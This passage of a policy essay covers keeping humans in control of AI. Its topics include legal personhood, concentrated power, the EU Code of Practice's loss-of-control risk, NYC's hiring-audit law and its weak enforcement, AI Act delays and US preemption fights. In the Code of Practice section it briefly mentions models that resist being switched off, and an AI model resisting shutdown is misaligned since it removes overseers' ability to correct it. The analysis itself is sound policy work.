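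Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can control autonomous AI at all, because an AI agent isn't a legal person that can hold duties and doesn't fear punishment. Veitch's example is software that runs on decentralised networks and manages its own money. But most AI runs in data centres owned by identifiable companies, which courts can fine. The argument is a reason to make the people who launch and host agents liable, as Kentucky's bill partly would, and to worry about systems with no particular host.

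The Regulatory Review objects that bans on AI personhood have no expiry date and that some declare AI isn't conscious, when whether AI is conscious is a scientific question. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the ban. This would do little to weaken human control, because a state can refuse AI the right to own property without deciding whether it has experiences.

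### Checks on concentrated power

People may lose influence to other people long before they lose it to machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the owners of AI could turn economic power into political power, then use that to increase their economic power. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. If these companies' models share a blind spot, many institutions will make the same mistake at once.

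Bank regulation offers a precedent. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have sorted the most important global banks into five groups, with stricter capital requirements for those whose failure would do more damage. They keep the top group empty to discourage banks from growing into it. A similar scheme for AI could require more of a supplier as more hospitals, courts and ministries came to rely on it. The supplier might have to help customers move to a competitor at the lowest level, and let an outside body run its service in an emergency at the highest.

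A company's capital is easier to measure than how much others depend on it. Officially recognizing a company as too important to fail can also make it more powerful. Breaking up large suppliers has a drawback too, because ten competing companies may hand work to AI faster than three would.

Officials need checks as well. In the past, a minister who wanted a tax office to audit her opponents needed hundreds of civil servants to go along with the order, and one of them might have called a journalist. If AI agents ran the office and she could instruct them directly, she would no longer need that cooperation. The law could require an official from an independent body to approve any change to the agents' instructions and send a record of it to a parliamentary committee. This would restore part of the check that civil servants provided, for the cost of a few salaries.

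### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act contains the EU's main rules for the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, a company has to work out how its model could cause harm, test the model, and compare the results with limits the company set beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also reports to the EU's AI Office, monitors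 the model after release and reports serious incidents.

These duties address models that resist being switched off or that could run a propaganda campaign. Gradual disempowerment can happen even with models that pass every test. If twenty companies each sell AI that does 3% of a country's paid work, together their AI does 60% of it. Each company can truthfully report that people can still shut its model down, but no single company can determine whether the country could manage with all twenty shut down.

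The Code asks signatories to look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole, so a conscientious company could consider its effect on jobs or democracy, but it would have information only about its own customers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Labour ministries, tax authorities and competition regulators do that kind of work. The AI Office could help them by collecting and combining comparable figures from every large provider on what its models are used for.

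### What one country can do alone

Measures that keep people in charge often slow things down or cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the greater these losses are, the stronger the incentive to evade the measures. If only some countries adopt them, the countries with the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

The problem is easier to solve within a country than between countries. A delivery company that keeps human dispatchers at an extra 30 cents per order will lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires every delivery company in the city to keep them, neither gains an advantage, because customers can't switch to a foreign company that is exempt. But a software exporter that had to keep people in similar roles would lose business to foreign rivals that didn't.

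It also matters whether a rule lowers a country's income by a fixed share or slows its growth. Suppose two countries start out equal and one adopts a rule that lowers its national income by 2%. It will still be 2% behind after 25 years. If the rule instead cuts its yearly growth from 4% to 2% while its rival keeps growing at 4%, the rival's economy will be about 62% larger by then. Reserving judges' and police officers' jobs for humans is probably closer to a fixed loss, but broad limits on the use of AI in research could easily slow growth.

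A country can still do a fair amount by itself. It can measure human influence, deny AI the right to own property, and put two people in charge of the agents in its tax office. Courts, police forces and election offices don't compete with foreign ones for customers. A public fund can buy shares in AI companies worldwide, as Norway's does, so citizens benefit even if the leading companies are elsewhere. If a country taxes AI services without others doing the same, the tax works better when it is based on where the customer is, since a company can move its computers abroad more easily than its customers. Large countries and the EU can also make suppliers accept conditions for access to their markets.

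Human control is hardest to protect in the armed forces, because a general who expects the enemy's drones to react in milliseconds will not want to wait for a human decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Every country has a selfish reason to want this. When the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, Americans benefited as much as Russians from having a person on duty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell from outside whether an officer can refuse to fire or only watches a screen. A treaty would need some way to check this, perhaps joint exercises in which each side feeds the other's officers a false alarm.

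## Are these rules obeyed and enforced?

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a recruiter makes up her own mind about the applicants her software ranks. Many rules on automated decisions depend on whether she does, and the company is usually the first to judge. New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023, provides the best evidence of what happens when companies make that judgment.

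### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't usually have to provide one. The law therefore gives applicants information rather than control, although they need to know about a score before they can contest it.

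For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

The study found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers, but it can't show that the other 95% broke the law, because outsiders don't know which employers the law covers. If only those 18 used a covered tool, every covered employer published an audit, but if 180 did, nine in ten failed to. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might think its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Of the 26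 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study based on 16 interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that line, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Those clients had a financial motive, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, and a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published ratio of 0.7 could cost much more.

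Even the published ratios may be too favourable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but also rejects 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 20 are women, the true ratio is 0.75. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits, partly because the city keeps no central collection.

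### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the regulator, rather than the employers, covering the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

Part of the reason may be that complaints didn't reach the department. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never got there, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

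The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Because all 32 companies had published audits, these findings don't show how many other companies evaded the law, but they suggest that the department missed problems in public documents.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it rarely looked for any. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems, and said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources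 were limited. *Null Compliance* had said the department had no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and seldom used it.

### When a company decides whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the rules cover a tool whose score gets 40% of the weight when an interview gets 35% and experience gets 25%. Changing those weights to 37%, 38% and 25% would exempt the tool, although nearly the same people would get the jobs.

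Outsiders can't see these weights, and many employers probably don't have any. Whatever the company's policy, a recruiter who reads the score before meeting the applicant may follow it closely, as people did with biased recommendations in the American experiment.

Other laws have the same weakness. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on the word "solely", SB 947 on "primarily" and California's privacy rules on "substantially replace". Such narrow triggers spare harmless uses and give companies a reason to rely less on software. But a company can also avoid the rules by describing its process differently, which is cheaper than changing it.

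*Null Compliance* suggests covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would burden some employers who barely look at the score. A milder remedy is to allow exemptions but make companies declare them. Under the AI Act, if a system's use is listed as high-risk but its provider considers it exempt, the provider must document why and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The EDPB, the board that represents the EU's data protection authorities, objected that this would give companies an incentive to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to. The final law kept the registration in a simpler form.

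A similar duty in New York would have required signed statements from employers who now say nothing. The city could have checked fifty of these statements at random to get the first real estimate of how many employers break the law.

### Who enforces the rules

Regulators are only one way to enforce a rule, and each of the alternatives depends on different people.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
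|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Can demand records and penalise many violations at once | Depends on its budget and on political support |
| Private lawsuit | Works even if the regulator does nothing, and can force a company to disclose documents | The victim has to know about the violation and find a lawyer |
| Union or group action | Spares individuals the cost and some of the risk of acting alone | Many people have no group to act for them |
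| Audit | Can find patterns that no single case reveals | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Reversal of the decision | Gives the person back some of what she lost | Helps only people whose cases someone examines |

Public enforcement can work well. The New York department that received two complaints about hiring software also enforces the city's rules on predictable work schedules. In 2025, Starbucks had to pay $38.9 million in compensation and penalties, up to about $2,600 per worker, for violations that affected more than 15,000 workers, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Levine Unveils 2026 Edition of the Employer Violations Dashboard* (2026). In the first months of 2026, the city also won nearly $5 million for delivery workers at Uber Eats and two other apps, according to the City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Secures Nearly $2M in Restitution* (2026).

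The difference is probably due to what workers can see. A barista knows when she has lost a shift and can prove it with the rota, but a rejected job applicant doesn't know whether software ranked her. Rules on automated decisions would be easier to enforce if they required evidence of compliance, such as a dated record of what the reviewer read and whom she called.

Enforcement also depends on funding. In May 2026, the mayor proposed a budget of $78.4 million for the department, which enforces dozens of laws, and the City Council wanted $32 million more, according to PoliticsNY's *NYC Council 'concerned' its worker protection laws are toothless* (2026).

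Private lawsuits don't need that money, but neither Local Law 144 nor SB 947 allows them. Such lawsuits would help the suspended courier more than the rejected applicant, because the courier knows that something happened to her. Her loss may still be too small to interest a lawyer unless many couriers sue together. The GDPR partly solves this problem by letting non-profit groups complain on people's behalf.

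Having to reverse a decision affects a company differently from paying a fine. A delivery platform fined $500 for unlawfully suspending a worker's account can treat the fine as a fee and leave the account closed. If it has to reopen the account and pay the lost wages, as the Platform Work Directive can require, it gains nothing from the suspension.

### What it costs to break the rule

In this example, a company's software flags 1,000 workers a year for suspension, 100 of them wrongly. A real review takes a manager 90 minutes and costs $90, at $60 an hour. A two-minute approval costs $2, so skipping the real reviews saves $88,000 a year. The penalty for each suspension without a real review is $500, the same as in SB 947.

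| How the rule is enforced | Assumptions | Expected cost to the company per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | Two workers prove a violation | $1,000 |
| Inspections | A one-in-ten chance that an inspector finds all 1,000 violations | $50,000 |
| Inspections and back pay | The same chance, plus $3,000 each for the 60 workers whom a real review would have cleared | $68,000 |
| Inspections, back pay and a class action | Also a one-in-twenty chance of paying $1,000 to each of the 1,000 workers | $118,000 |

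Obeying the law is cheaper only in the last row. If complaints were the only means of enforcement, the penalty would have to rise from $500 to $44,000 per case to match the $88,000 saving. If inspections and fines were the only means, the chance of an inspection would have to be just over one in six, so more inspectors could replace the class action.

All these figures are invented, and they assume that the company cares only about money and knows the odds. Real companies also worry about their reputation and don't want to lose good workers by mistake. But some violations stay hidden even during an inspection, which makes breaking the law cheaper than it appears in the table. Large awards also have a drawback, since a company facing a $1 million claim may settle even if its reviews were sound.

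### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can't be enforced until they apply. The AI omnibus delayed the start date for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay in its preamble. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Lawmakers argued that the added costs of starting on time would have outweighed the benefits.

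The data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that AI was changing fast and a delay could leave people's rights unprotected. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. They also conceded that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective" (opinion on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian authority's website).

The argument about standards is stronger for providers, who have to design and test a system against detailed requirements, than for deployers. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to give its reviewers enough time or to tell workers before it introduces an AI system. Lawmakers could have let those duties start in 2026 and postponed the rest, although deployers would then have had to oversee some systems that providers hadn't designed for human oversight.

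The omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program before the deadline, it can keep selling that program without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the data protection authorities had objected as early as 2021 to exempting existing systems. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid improvements. It may matter less for products built on language models, which companies update often, but someone will have to decide which updates count as significant.

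In the meantime, the AI Act's bans remain in force, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that most transparency duties began on schedule in August 2026, so a company generally has to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. The GDPR, discrimination law and national labour law still apply.

If a manager dismisses a packer this month on an AI system's recommendation, the AI Act doesn't yet require the employer to have assigned a competent person to oversee the system. The packer therefore has to rely on national dismissal law and perhaps Article 22 of the GDPR.

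### Can Washington override state laws?

American protections come mostly from states and cities, and the federal government has tried to override, or preempt, them. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes one attempt by Republicans in Congress in November 2025. The next month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on states, but it can't repeal their laws. The privacy group EPIC, which has fought each of these moves, argues that no president or agency can repeal them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

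Congress could preempt state AI laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft bill that would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the largest AI developers would face audits twice a year. Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

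Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections, though a federal standard could follow.

The effect of any override depends on its wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the June draft as covering state laws on AI *development*. Under a narrow reading, the draft would leave in place most rules about how employers use a finished tool, such as SB 947, Local Law 144 and the Illinois ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026. California's companion chatbot law is more exposed because it regulates how companies' products must behave. A ban on all state regulation of AI would threaten all these laws.

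A federal ban on state AI rules would be least likely to affect laws that don't mention AI. For example, a state law that requires a good reason for every dismissal protects workers whether a person or a program decides to fire them, and the ban would probably leave that law in place. Federal rights would also remain, such as a rejected borrower's right to be told why and a welfare claimant's right to a hearing.

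### What regulators can see

Even a determined regulator needs access to an AI system to check whether it follows the rules. New York City's rules on hiring tools apply to employers, but most employers rent these tools from vendors, many of which are based elsewhere. The employer and its auditor typically can't inspect the vendor's software or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm and what evidence to collect.

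The AI Act avoids part of this problem by giving providers duties of their own. When the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the omnibus makes the EU's AI Office the system's main supervisor, with powers to demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. The preamble says the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but gives no number. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. The law firm CMS lists the slow creation of these authorities among the reasons for the delay.

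An equality body that wants a company's AI Act documents must now go through the authority that supervises the market for AI systems, which has to respond without undue delay. The body can still ask the company directly if another law gives it that power. Going through the authority could spare companies duplicate requests, but an understaffed authority could delay a discrimination case.

Having experts in government isn't enough if regulators don't consult them. The New York department could have asked the city's technology office for help with the 32 audits but didn't. It has since agreed to consult that office more often and to ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. A demonstration would also let the department test recruiters with planted errors.

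Governments don't always know which AI tools they use. A 2026 state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, which may mean better reporting, more tools or both.

Finally, the records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, while the Uber drivers' cases took about three years. A worker who learns in month seven that software chose her for dismissal may find that her employer has lawfully deleted the evidence. Keeping logs until the deadline for a legal claim has passed would solve this, but would leave the people in them with somewhat less privacy. A company that has to prove that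 a person reviewed the case, as Uber had to, already has a good reason to keep the logs.
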